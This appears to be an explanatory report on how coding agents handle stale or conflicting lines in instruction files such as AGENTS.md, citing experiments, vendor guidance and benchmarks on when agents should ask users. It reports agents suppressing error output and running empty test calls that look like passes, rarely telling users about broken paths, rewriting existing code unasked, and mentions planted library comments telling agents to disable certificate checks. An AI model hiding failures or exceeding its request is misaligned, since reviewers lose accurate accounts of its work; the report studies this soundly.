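A missing path can still be a false alarm, as many were in Ghimire and Damian's study. The error also doesn't show where the code went, and the agent may not recognise it as an error.

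### An experiment with three stale lines

Mehtiyev and colleagues chose three stale lines from open-source projects, each giving a different kind of guidance.

| Project | What the stale line gives | What changed | Whether the tasks needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow | The command for one group of tests | The tests moved to another folder | Yes, to check every fix |
| cog | The file that contains the predictor interface | The interface moved to another file | No |
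| aghub | The steps for adding an agent, including the folder for its code | The folder moved to a separate package | Only if the agent had to find that code |

The 22 tasks were bugs that the projects' own tests could detect, most of them small defects that the researchers had added. Half of the bug reports named the faulty function, and the other half described only the affected area, for example "some agent descriptor behavior is wrong" (a descriptor is the code that describes an agent aghub supports).

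Each task ran with three versions of the instruction file, in which the line was left stale, corrected to the current path, or deleted. The code stayed the same, so any difference between the stale and corrected versions comes from the wrong path. The deleted version shows whether agents need the line at all. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each did every task five or seven times per version, for 732 runs in total. Both ran in Claude Code, which loaded the instruction file as usual, and the prompt contained only the bug report.

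### Why agents used the old path in only two projects

This table shows how many runs used the old path, meaning that the agent ran, read or wrote something there.

| Stale line | Left stale | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

The difference between projects seems to depend on whether the task led the agent to what the line describes. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent used the documented test command. Sonnet copied it whole in 35 of 40 runs.

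In cog, the agents never had to look anything up. Reports that named the faulty function also named its file, and when a report was broad, the agents learned where to look by listing the package or running the tests. They found the right file within two calls and ignored the old location, although it was in their context in every session.

The aghub results show the effect of the task most clearly, because the same line gave different results with the two kinds of report. With a broad report, Haiku used the old folder in all 20 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. Haiku started by listing the folder, while Sonnet usually ran the tests, then searched the folder for the code behind the failing test. When the report named the function, Haiku mostly searched for that name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs.

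Sonnet still used the old folder in 12 of 20 runs where the report named a function and gave its current module. A stale line can therefore override correct information in the request. The counts for Sonnet in aghub depend on a late correction. The researchers found that their detection program had missed some relative paths, and fixing it changed the result for 19 Sonnet runs.

The experiment can't show that stale test commands are generally riskier than stale code locations. It included only one example of each, and the two came from different projects with different tasks. If the cog tasks had required the agent to find the predictor interface, the old location might have misled it too. Mehtiyev and colleagues hypothesize that stale lines do the most harm when they describe a step that many tasks share.

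A developer reading the transcripts would have had trouble tracing the mistake to the instruction file. In the 133 runs that used an old path, agents cited the file beforehand in only two. They never opened it in any of the 133 because Claude Code had already loaded it.

### How a run with no tests looked like a success

pyflow's stale command tells pytest, a program that runs Python tests, to look in the old folder, `tests/ifds`. The agents shortened the output with `tail` or `head`, which print only the last or first lines. A typical Sonnet run in which the report named the faulty function went like this:

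1. Sonnet changes the function and runs the documented command to check the fix, with a pipe to `tail` (a pipe sends one program's output to another).
2. pytest can't find the folder. It prints a message that the folder is missing and no tests ran, then exits with an error code.
3. `tail` prints the last lines of this message. It has done its own job correctly, so it exits with code 0, which means success.
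4. The shell, the program that runs the commands, returns the code from `tail` and discards the one from pytest.
5. Claude Code receives a 0 and doesn't mark the call as an error.
6. Sonnet finds the tests in their new folder, often by searching the repository, and runs them.

No program malfunctions in this sequence. According to pytest's *Exit codes* page, pytest returns code 0 when it collected tests and all of them passed, 4 when the command line was wrong, and 5 when it found no tests. But in Bash, a widely used shell, a series of piped commands returns the exit code of the last command unless the user has turned on the pipefail option, according to GNU's *Pipelines* page. The series can therefore return 0 even when pytest returned 4 or 5.

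In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't mark any of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the fix was one of these calls. This never happened in the 40 Sonnet runs with the corrected command.

The output text still showed that something was wrong. In all 40 Sonnet runs, the first empty test run printed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run, and Sonnet then ran the real tests. Haiku often made the problem harder to see by adding `2>/dev/null`, which discards error messages, to a command. It did this in 16 of the 38 runs where it used the old path.

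A program that checks only exit codes would not have detected the problem, and neither would an evaluation that counts any call to pytest as a check of the fix.

Claude Code marked errors more often in aghub, where agents mostly searched a missing folder. Among the runs that used the old folder, it marked errors in 20 of 24 with Haiku and 13 of 31 with Sonnet. Pipes may explain some of the unmarked cases. Others may have gone unmarked because Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, accepts exit code 1 as a valid result from certain search commands, including `find`. `find` normally returns 1 when the folder doesn't exist, so this exception could hide a broken reference. The experiment tested only Claude Code, and other harnesses may handle exit codes differently.

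### What the stale lines cost

The stale lines had no detectable effect on whether agents fixed the bug. Agents fixed it in 242 of 244 runs with a stale line, 240 of 244 with a corrected one, and 242 of 244 with the line deleted.

The agents solved almost all of these tasks, though, so the tasks could hardly have shown harm. A broken reference may matter more on harder tasks. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Failures mostly came from what the agent wrongly believed or didn't know. They typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. An agent that mistook an empty test run for a pass would hold such a false belief. Zhao and colleagues studied failures in general, so their results don't show how often a stale instruction causes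 one.

The researchers also compared the amount of work. The next table gives the median number of tool calls per task, averaged over each project's tasks.

| Stale line and model | Left stale | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command, Sonnet | 7.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Test command, Haiku | 16.0 | 18.2 | 14.0 |
| Code location, Sonnet | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Code location, Haiku | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
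| Procedure, Sonnet | 7.9 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Procedure, Haiku | 12.4 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

The study found only one difference between stale and corrected lines that it could distinguish from chance. Sonnet made about two more calls per run, an increase of a third, when the test command was stale. The evidence is moderate. The median was higher in seven of the eight tasks, and the 95% interval excludes zero. But after a correction for the number of comparisons, the interval includes zero, and the researchers label the finding exploratory. Sonnet also used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the stale command, 195,000 against 152,000, but this difference could be chance.

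Haiku made fewer calls on average with the stale command than with the corrected one. This probably doesn't mean the stale command helped, because Haiku's runs varied so much that the estimated differences for single tasks ranged from 18 fewer calls to 9 more. An increase of two calls could easily go unnoticed in data like these, so the lack of a detectable difference doesn't show that the stale command added no calls.

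In aghub, how many calls the stale line added seemed to depend on the bug report. It added about two calls for each model when the report was broad, but almost none when the report named a function, even though Sonnet still searched the old folder in most of those runs. These estimates are exploratory too.

Two wasted calls matter little for one bug, but every later session that runs the command may waste two more. At Sonnet's rate, 100 such sessions would waste about 200 calls, which a one-line correction would have prevented. Mehtiyev and colleagues compare this to interest on a debt. They measured the extra work caused by each encounter with a stale line but not how often agents encounter one in ordinary work, so the total for a real project is unknown.

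The extra work also doesn't show in the finished code. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, all 15 Sonnet runs produced identical patches, whether the command was stale, corrected or missing. A reviewer reading only the patch couldn't have known that some of those agents had first run a test command that tested nothing.

### Recovery without a correction

Agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs where they used an old path. In pyflow, recovery meant later running tests from somewhere else; in aghub, it meant working in the current folder. Agents searched the repository first in 98 of the 130 recoveries and went straight to the right place in the other 32. The median recovery took two calls.

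The agents mentioned the wrong path to the user much less often. Only 21 of the 133 final replies identified it:

| Project and model | Runs that used the old path | Recovered | Named the problem in the final reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, Sonnet | 40 | 40 | 17 |
| pyflow, Haiku | 38 | 36 | 3 |
| aghub, Sonnet | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| aghub, Haiku | 24 | 23 | 1 |

All 17 of Sonnet's disclosures came from the 20 pyflow runs in which the bug report named the function. In those runs, Sonnet usually ran into the stale command near the end, while checking its fix. With a broad report, it ran into the command near the beginning, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it in the final reply. Perhaps the problem was no longer prominent by the time Sonnet wrote its summary. But the two kinds of report described different bugs, so the timing may not be the cause.

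A broken path may also seem less worth reporting than a convention conflict because it affects only how the agent reaches the fix, not the code it delivers. Sonnet's patch contained nothing that needed explaining once it had found the tests.

None of the 133 replies suggested correcting the stale line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The prompt asked only for a bug fix, so the agents weren't required to do either. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md in its final reply, and it often added that it had left the file alone because the file wasn't part of the bug. Many developers would want an agent to keep unrelated edits out of a bug fix. The results show what these agents do by default, and they might well correct the file if asked.

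By default, an agent that finds a stale line finishes its task without fixing it, and the maintainer who could fix it usually doesn't hear about the problem. This helps the line survive, and the next agent starts with the same wrong path.

### Correcting a line or deleting it

A maintainer who finds a stale line can correct it or delete it. Deleting is easier because nobody has to find out where the code went. Deletion also eliminated most visits to old paths, but only correction eliminated all of them.

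In aghub, agents still used the old folder in 20 of the 80 runs after the stale line was removed, although no file named that folder any more. All 20 were among the 40 runs with a broad report. The agents had guessed from the code's structure that the core package would contain an agents folder, which was sensible because the project used to have one there. Some of the 55 visits with the stale line in place might therefore have happened without it.

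Sonnet made 7.8 calls whether the test command was stale or deleted, and 5.8 when it was correct. Without a documented command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the right tests. Haiku's results don't show the same pattern, so the evidence that correcting a stale command saves effort comes from one model and one command.

Deleting the line had no visible disadvantage in cog, where no task needed it. A maintainer who doesn't know the new path can reasonably delete a line like that, but a command that agents use to check most of their fixes is worth correcting.

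## Should the rule or the code prevail by default?

Whether the rule or the code should prevail depends on whether the team still wants the rule followed. An agent often can't find that out, so it needs a default to follow unless it finds evidence against it. The most sensible default depends on the kind of rule. The code should usually prevail over a documented line that only describes the code, but a rule should usually prevail if it prohibits something, requires a step or belongs to a planned change.

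### The same behaviour scored in opposite ways

Two of the experiments set up almost the same conflict, and agents mostly followed the written rule in both. Xu and Wu counted this as a failure, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted it as a success if the new code also passed its tests.

| | Xu and Wu | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Uses one convention throughout | Uses one convention throughout |
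| Written rule | Prescribes the other convention | Prescribes the other convention |
| What the researchers assume | The team moved on and the rule is stale | The rule states what the team now wants |
| An agent that follows the rule | Fails | Succeeds |

Each way of scoring is reasonable given its assumption, but an agent may not be able to tell from the files which assumption is true. Xu and Wu mention no commit history that would have shown an agent when the team switched from print() to logging. If the files were the same but the team had just decided to move to print() instead, the runs that Xu and Wu counted as failures would be successes. Zhu and colleagues left less doubt, because the rule in their task description was written to take precedence over the existing code.

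The two studies therefore show how strongly agents follow rules, but not whether they should. Choosing a default would require knowing how often each kind of conflict occurs and how much harm each mistake does. Nobody has measured this across real projects, and the answer probably depends on what the rule covers. Most of the broken import rules that Ghimire and Damian found had never matched the code, so they can't be stale. Letting the code prevail over them would usually have been wrong, unless the rule's author had made a mistake. A line that gives a library's version, like the one about React 18 at Supabase, is much more likely to be out of date when it disagrees with the code.

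### The case for the written rule

The argument for following the rule rests on three premises:

- People entitled to direct the work wrote the instruction file or approved it.
- A rule can express something the code can't show, such as a goal the team hasn't reached.
- If instructions rank above the contents of other files, text that an attacker plants in those files can do less harm.

The premise about authority resembles how vendors already settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", in which every instruction has an authority level and the model prioritizes instructions with higher authority. But the people who wrote the rule may also have written and reviewed the code, perhaps more recently. A defender of the rule can reply that approving a commit mostly means accepting that one change, whereas a line in an instruction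 file is meant for whoever writes the next change.

This reply works only while the team still wants what the rule prescribes. The authority belongs to the team, and a stale rule no longer expresses what its members want. Kearns reports that the official guidance for AGENTS.md lets a user's explicit instructions override the file, which fits this view. The Chain of Command doesn't settle the matter either, because it ranks only instructions, and existing code isn't an instruction.

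The Codex repository's AGENTS.md, for example, states a goal that the code can't show. It directs contributors to resist adding code to codex-core, an already large Rust package, and to use another package or create a new one. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Production AGENTS.md* that agents tend to put code in the most obvious place, which in a large project is usually the central package. An agent that followed precedent would add to codex-core because so much code is already there, and the rule is meant to prevent this.

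Sometimes the reason for a rule lies outside the repository. OpenAI gives the example of a clean-up that renames an event from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The change compiles, but other software that waits for the old name would stop receiving the event. The team wrote a rule to protect these events "even while experimental", and the repository's code doesn't show who depends on them. A draft page by the Apache Software Foundation, still under review, describes AGENTS.md as the only place where an agent is reliably told what it must not do.

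Many lines in a rules file, though, don't contain goals or reasons that are missing from the code. For example, "The dashboard uses React 18" repeats information that package.json records more reliably. The argument from unseen goals and reasons therefore supports following only the rules whose content the code can't supply.

The security premise also applies to only some conflicts between rules and code. Suppose an installed library contains a comment telling agents to turn off certificate checks, which confirm that a program is talking to the right server. An agent that ranks AGENTS.md above file contents will follow a rule there against turning them off. But an attacker gains nothing from a choice between print() and logging. An attacker who can commit to the repository could also edit AGENTS.md, where the planted text would have more authority than in any source file.

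However, much of what an agent reads never went through the project's review, including installed packages, web pages and program output. So the security argument is a reason to restrict what counts as precedent. The agent can learn a logging style from the project's own committed code without letting any file override a security rule.

### The case for the existing code

The opposing argument has premises of its own:

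- The existing code runs and passes its tests, so its conventions are known to work in this project.
- Team members reviewed the code, often more recently than they last read the instruction file.
- New code is easier to read, search and change if it matches the code around it.

Working code is strong evidence of which convention to follow wherever new code has to exchange data with it. In Xu and Wu's kanbanlite project, for example, tests broke after Codex CLI replaced the Column enumeration. The same applies to the format modules use to pass amounts of money to each other.

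When a choice affects only one function, working code proves much less, because the other option would often work too. Zhu and colleagues also point out that code shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why. A chain of if-statements may reflect an old requirement or just a developer's preference, so an agent can't tell whether it has to preserve it.

A reviewer may approve a bug fix without endorsing every convention in it, so passing review is weaker evidence for a convention than it seems. Code can also become outdated, as rules can. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* notes that a migration rule and an old implementation may contain different versions of the same fact, with nothing to mark which is current. An agent searching for examples will find a module untouched for five years as easily as one from last week.

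The argument from consistency holds only if the existing code is consistent. Kearns criticises the instruction "Follow existing patterns" because it doesn't specify which implementation is standard, and suggests naming a file to copy, such as `services/api/routes/users.py`. A general preference for existing code has the same problem. In a project with mixed styles, the agent would probably copy whatever code is closest to its change, as agents did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

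Matching the old code also adds work if the team plans to replace that code. This hardly matters for small mechanical conversions, since one more logging call takes seconds to convert, while a module in a style used nowhere else may confuse people until the conversion is finished. It adds more work when the team is replacing a library, because each new use may come to depend on details of how the old library behaves.

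### Applying Xu and Wu's sentence to a target rule

Xu and Wu's added sentence, with its instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code", is the clearest existing statement of the code-first default. It worked very well on stale files, but it would go wrong on a target rule, which the existing code does not yet follow.

Ghimire and Damian give an invented example of a project rule: "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it." Moment is a JavaScript library for handling dates. Suppose 40 files in a project still import it, three already use the replacement, and a developer asks an agent to show due dates on invoices. An agent that followed the most common practice in the code would import moment in a 41st file, adding to the code that the team wants to remove.

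The sentence also requires the agent to report the inconsistency, so an attentive developer could still catch the mistake. But Xu and Wu also advise teams to use the reported conflicts to correct the instruction file. A team that didn't check each conflict first might delete the one line that kept new code from interfering with its migration.

A careful agent might avoid the error. It could argue that the documentation and the code don't disagree, because "We are replacing it" implies that the code still uses moment. It might also decide that a choice of library isn't a "convention". But if the line were only "Do not import moment", neither the wording nor the current code would indicate a migration, and the literal reading would be much more tempting.

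Keeping the sentence in a user-level file also means that two colleagues could make the same request in the same repository and get different code, because only one of them had added the sentence.

A team could state in its own file that a certain rule takes precedence over existing code. This should work in Codex CLI because, according to OpenAI, files closer to the current folder override earlier ones. It is less certain to work in Claude Code. Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either rule when a user-level rule conflicts with a project rule.

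Xu and Wu go further and recommend that harness makers put the code-first rule in the system prompt, where it would reach every user. The evidence doesn't yet support this, because the same default would then apply to the moment ban and the rule about codex-core, and their experiment included no rules like these.

### Rules for the agent and descriptions of the code

Xu and Wu's distinction between rules for the agent and descriptions of the code could narrow the default. An agent should follow a rule but can check a description against the code, and they suggest that model makers train models to do this.

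The distinction between descriptions and rules is sound. A description that disagrees with the code is normally wrong, whereas code that breaks a rule about imports may well need to change. An agent also loses little by trusting the code over a description, because it can usually find the same fact in the code. In a study that Kearns summarises, Gloaguen and colleagues found that general overviews of a repository did not help agents reach the relevant code more efficiently, although agents generally followed specific instructions. Ghimire and Damian conclude that instruction files are good maps but less reliable rulebooks.

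Many lines, however, both describe the current code and direct future changes. One of Anthropic's examples of a well-written instruction is "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`". This describes where the handlers are and directs the agent to put new ones there. Ghimire and Damian's illustration includes the line "Only `src/server/db/` may import `@prisma/client`" (a library for working with databases), which could summarise the present code, restrict future code, or do both.

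It helps to consider the description and the instruction in such a line separately. The agent can check the description against the repository. If the description is false, the agent then has to decide whether the instruction still has a purpose.

- If `src/api/handlers/` no longer exists and all the handlers are in `src/routes/`, the instruction has lost its purpose. Its point was to keep the handlers together, and the agent now serves that point by using the new folder.
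- If the folder exists but a third of the handlers are elsewhere, the instruction may still be useful. The team could be gathering them in one place.
- If three files outside `src/server/db/` import the database library, the restriction probably keeps its purpose, since limiting access to the database is useful even when some code breaks the limit.

The wording of a bare command won't show whether it still has a purpose, but a stated reason usually would.

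Sorting lines by kind will also produce mistakes, since the human reviewer and the language models in Zarzycki's census sometimes disagreed. A fixed default would be more predictable, but it would be wrong for whole groups of rules. A misclassified line causes only one wrong choice, which a developer can spot if the agent reports the conflict.

### A default for each kind of rule

The choice can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the team still wants the rule followed, *L* the cost of ignoring a rule it still wants, and *D* the cost of following a rule it has given up. Following the rule is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as:

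*p* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

If following an obsolete rule would do as much harm as ignoring one still in force, the agent should follow any rule that is more likely than not to be in force. If ignoring the rule would do nine times as much harm, as it might for a ban that protects outside users, a 10% chance that the rule is in force is enough to justify following it. These ratios are illustrative, but the harm varies between rules, so one default can't suit everything in an instruction file.

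| Kind of line | Example | Default | What should change the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | "The dashboard uses React 18" | Code | Evidence that the code is the mistake |
| Style preference | "Use print() for messages" | Code if nearby code is uniform, otherwise the rule | A stated reason, or recent files that follow the rule |
| Target rule | "Do not import 'moment'; we are replacing it" | Rule, in new code | Evidence that the team abandoned the change |
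| Required workflow step | "Run the tests before you commit" | Rule | A newer step that serves the same purpose |
| Prohibition that past commits ignored | "The GUI must not import cmk/base" | Rule | A recorded exception, or a maintainer's decision |

The choice between rule and code is most evenly balanced for style preferences. If an unexplained rule says to use print() but the project uses logging everywhere, the rule could be stale, or the code could have drifted from it. Choosing wrongly does little harm either way, so it is reasonable to favor consistency and follow the code. Agents currently do the opposite. If the code mixes styles, the rule is useful because it picks one.

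Existing code gives an agent little reason to skip a required workflow step, such as running the tests. If half of the recent commits broke the tests, perhaps nobody ran them, but the agent still should. If the documented command no longer exists, the step still has a purpose, so the agent should find and run the current command.

Violations in old code mean the least when the rule is a prohibition. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues, in which developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct errors made by AI, usually by adding a new prohibition. Violations that predate such a rule are the reason it was added. Cai and colleagues also checked the affected code for 160 rule updates and found that it followed the rules more often after the update. Complying with a prohibition is also usually easy, because the agent can often reach the same result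 another way. If it can't, it should ask the user about the conflict.

Although the "use npm" line looks like a required step, it should have a different default from other required steps because wrongly following it can break the automated build. If that mistake is four times as harmful as wrongly using pnpm, the agent should run npm only if the rule is more than 80% likely to be in force. In the illustrative calculation with a reviewed switch to pnpm, the rule was 94% likely to be stale, so the agent should use pnpm.

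A developer who likes Xu and Wu's approach could use a narrower instruction based on these defaults:

```
If a line in a project's documentation only describes the code, and the
code shows otherwise, follow the code. If a line states a style preference,
match nearby code where that code is uniform. Keep following lines that
prohibit something, require a step or belong to a planned change, even if
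existing code does not comply. Name each conflict in your final reply.
```

Nobody has tested this wording. It leaves more to the agent's judgement than the original sentence does, so agents may apply it less reliably.

### Writing new code and rewriting old code

These defaults apply to new code. Converting existing code to match a rule is a separate, much riskier decision, and a line in an instruction file is not enough to authorise it.

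A reviewer can see and reject a new function written in the wrong style, but an agent that converts nine existing files changes code that the request didn't mention and that other code may rely on. When Codex CLI did this in Xu and Wu's experiment, the original tests usually failed. They never failed when it left existing code alone.

Rewriting the code would have been doubtful even if the rules had been targets, because a team replacing a library may want to convert one module at a time or wait until a release is out. The failed tests show that the agents changed names and formats the tests depended on, without being asked to. They don't prove that the conversions were wrong in principle, since a planned migration often changes its tests too.

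Current vendor guidance at least partly supports this separation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* includes a sample prompt instructing the agent to preserve the behaviour that callers rely on before it consolidates or removes code, unless the task requires a change. Under that instruction, removing the Column enumeration would have been an error, because other code imported it.

Edits inside existing functions fall between the two cases. If a function already contains six logging calls, a seventh message should normally use logging too, even if the instruction file prescribes print(), because a function that mixes two styles is harder to read than one that uses the wrong style throughout. Under a target rule such as "Do not import moment", an agent fixing a bug in a file that already imports moment can leave that import alone and still comply. Adding the import to another file would break the rule.

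### What vendors say about existing conventions

Xu and Wu report that Claude Code's documentation explains how to handle conflicts between two instruction files but not between an instruction file and the code. Anthropic advises removing contradictory instructions, since Claude may otherwise pick one arbitrarily. However, Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md in emphatic terms, which favours the file over the code.

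OpenAI's published guidance supports both the documented rules and the existing code, without ranking them. The recommended prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* requires the agent to follow the codebase's existing patterns, naming and formatting, and adds "if you must diverge, state why". According to the same page, OpenAI trained the model to adhere closely to AGENTS.md. When AGENTS.md prescribes print() and the code uses logging, the agent can't satisfy both, but the prompt implies that an agent that follows the file should explain why it departed from the code. Codex CLI almost never gave such an explanation in Xu and Wu's ordinary set-up, although that experiment used the newer GPT-6 Sol and possibly a different prompt.

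The newer GPT-6.2 guide puts more responsibility on developers, who should describe the conventions and the behaviour that existing callers depend on. Its sample prompt favours reusing existing classes, methods and interfaces, but only "as long as they preserve correctness". An agent that followed this prompt would have a reason not to store money as floating-point numbers just because other modules do.

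Other published prompts favour the code more openly. The June 2025 prompt for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, reproduced in simonw's *System prompt for Gemini CLI*, requires the agent to "rigorously adhere to existing project conventions". The open-source agent opencode has a prompt for Gemini models that uses the same wording and tells the agent to look at the surrounding code, tests and configuration first. A written rule could also count as a project convention, but an agent that starts with the code will probably find its conventions there.

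The opencode prompt also requires the agent to verify that a library has "established usage within the project" before using it. This is a sensible protection against inventing dependencies, but it would wrongly approve a library that is being phased out, such as moment, which 40 files still import.

Published prompts are also becoming a less complete guide to vendors' choices. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses over one quarter of 2026 and found that policy on agent behavior was moving from prompt text into configuration.

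## When should an agent ask, and when is it enough to report the conflict?

A default determines which source an agent should follow, but the agent still has to decide whether to involve the user. It can act silently, act and report the conflict, ask before acting, or stop and hand the task back. The drawbacks of each option depend partly on whether a user is available to reply.

| Response | User present | Agent working unattended |
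|---|---|---|
| Act silently | No interruption, but a wrong choice stays hidden until it causes trouble | The same, and the reviewer sees only the finished patch |
| Act and report | About a minute of reading | The same, if someone reads the report before merging |
| Ask before acting | A few minutes and a break in concentration | The disputed work waits until somebody returns |
| Stop | The user has to take over or restart the task | All work waits, including parts the conflict doesn't affect |

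An agent can act without asking or reporting when an apparent conflict turns out not to be real, for example because the lint configuration contains an exception for the file. If the conflict is real, the agent should at least report it, since a report takes little effort.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

A simple rule covers the choice between asking and going ahead. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's preferred option is wrong, *L* the time needed to repair the mistake, and *c* the time a question takes from the user. The agent should ask when:

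*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the preferred option has a 6% chance of being wrong, as pnpm did in the illustrative calculation, and a question takes 5 minutes of the user's time. The repair times below are also illustrative.

| Mistake | Repair | Expected cost | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function in the wrong style | 10 minutes | 0.6 minutes | Act and report |
| A library added with the wrong package manager | 20 minutes | 1.2 minutes | Act and report |
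| Money stored in the wrong format | 8 hours | 28.8 minutes | Ask |

At these values, a question is worthwhile only if the mistake would take more than about 83 minutes to repair.

The rule is a special case of a method from decision theory. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a question's value as the expected result of acting on the answer minus the expected result of acting now. Acting now has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and acting on a reliable answer has none, so the question is worth *p* × *L*. In their method, a language model estimates how likely each possible user intention is and simulates the user's answers. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, but not on code.

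An answer often won't settle the matter, because the user may not know why the project rule exists or may misremember the decision. The rule for when to ask doesn't account for this. If an answer only halves the chance of error, from 6% to 3%, the question about money is worth 14.4 minutes instead of 28.8. That still justifies asking, but a user who knows nothing about the payment code is the wrong person to ask.

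It also assumes that the probability is well calibrated, meaning that the agent is wrong in about 6 of every 100 cases where it estimates 6%. An overconfident agent will ask too rarely. Neither the style example nor the money example depends much on the exact figure. Asking about money is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds about 1%. Asking about style is never worthwhile if there are only two options, because the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so guessing loses at most half of ten minutes on average, and the question itself takes five.

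The repair times apply when nobody notices the mistake early, but a report can help someone catch it sooner. Suppose a reviewer who reads the report catches the wrong money format 90% of the time, before the program has stored any amounts, and the early fix takes 20 minutes. The expected repair time then falls to 0.06 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 480), or about 4 minutes, and reporting takes slightly less time than asking if the report can be read in a minute or less. If the reviewer catches only 80% of such mistakes, the expected repair time is 6.7 minutes and the agent should ask. A report can therefore replace a question only where someone reliably reads it.

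In an unattended session, a question also delays the work until the user returns. If that takes ten hours and each hour of waiting sets the team back by the equivalent of three minutes of work, a 5-minute question uses the equivalent of 35 minutes, more than the 28.8 minutes at stake. The agent should then finish the work on a separate branch, where it puts no customer's money at risk until somebody merges it. It should keep the disputed part easy to replace and put the question at the top of the pull request.

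Stopping makes sense when the next step is hard to undo and nobody is available to answer. For example, an agent shouldn't convert every stored amount in a live database if it is only 94% sure that it should. Even then, it can usually leave out only that step and complete the rest.

### What happens when agents can ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents know when to ask for help. Each of its 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks had three to five "blockers", gaps that an agent can't fill without help. In the software tasks, 31% of the blockers were contradictions, and the rest were missing or ambiguous information. In one contradiction, one requirement called for only the strongest confidence rating for each security flaw, and another called for every rating.

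Agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, a language model that gave the answer if a question targeted a blocker and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". These are the results for the software tasks, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Solved with all information given | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers resolved | Questions that were relevant |
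|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The rates in the second column are low partly because an agent had to resolve every blocker to solve a task. An agent with a one-in-three chance of resolving each of three blockers would resolve all three in about 4% of attempts. Still, all four models left most blockers unresolved. The newer GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the blockers and solved 32% of the software tasks, so the four models' results may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

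Agents also asked questions that didn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per software task, and only about a quarter of them targeted a blocker. If each question took five minutes to answer, the rest would have used about 17 minutes of a person's time per task. GPT-5.3 Codex asked only 1.5 questions per task and mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions. But the simulated colleague was strict and rejected broad questions that a human might have answered usefully.

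Trinh and colleagues' results combine all types of blocker, so they don't show how well agents handle contradictions. In a side test on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description and couldn't explore the database. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%, but the drop was smallest for contradictions, often because the description contained both conflicting statements. A conflict between AGENTS.md and a lockfile is harder to spot, since the agent has to look at the lockfile too.

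The benchmark also prevents agents from resolving a conflict the easiest way, by searching the repository. Its designers kept the answers out of it and flattened the commit history. In a real project, the history often shows whether a rule such as "use npm" is out of date, so an agent that asks before checking wastes the user's time.

Other experiments suggest that better methods can improve how many questions an agent asks and which ones. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) tested agents on standard bug-fixing tasks with important details removed. A system that separated the search for missing information from the coding solved 69.4% of them, against 61.2% for a standard single agent, and it asked fewer questions on simple tasks. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding questions that targeted a blocker and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. On tasks it had not seen in training,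 the model then resolved more blockers, and a higher share of its questions were relevant.

An agent can avoid needless questions by checking whether the answer would make any difference. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that generates programs under alternative answers, runs them, and keeps a question only if the programs behave differently. On a benchmark of coding questions, the method had the best balance of necessary and unnecessary questions among those compared, with all four agents tested. It would probably keep a question about whether to store money as whole cents or floating-point numbers. It would probably drop one about whether to use npm or pnpm, because the finished program behaves the same either way. But the wrong tool can break the build, so for conflicts over tools the check would have to include the build.

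Limiting the number of questions an agent asks can also help, at least in customer service. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, found that agents limited to one to three questions kept 86 to 94% of their task score, while the burden on users fell by 36 to 73%. They rate a question as valuable only if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or with its tools, and can expect the user to know it. In the money example, a good question would be "Should invoice totals be whole cents, as in the existing modules, or floating-point numbers, as CLAUDE.md prescribes?" The user can answer in a word or two without investigating the conflict first.

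### When in the task to ask

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed information from the request and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the expected steps. In tasks that used online tools, information about the goal had to come early. Agents succeeded in 78% of cases when it arrived after 10% of the steps and 50% when it arrived after 30%, compared with 40% when it never arrived.

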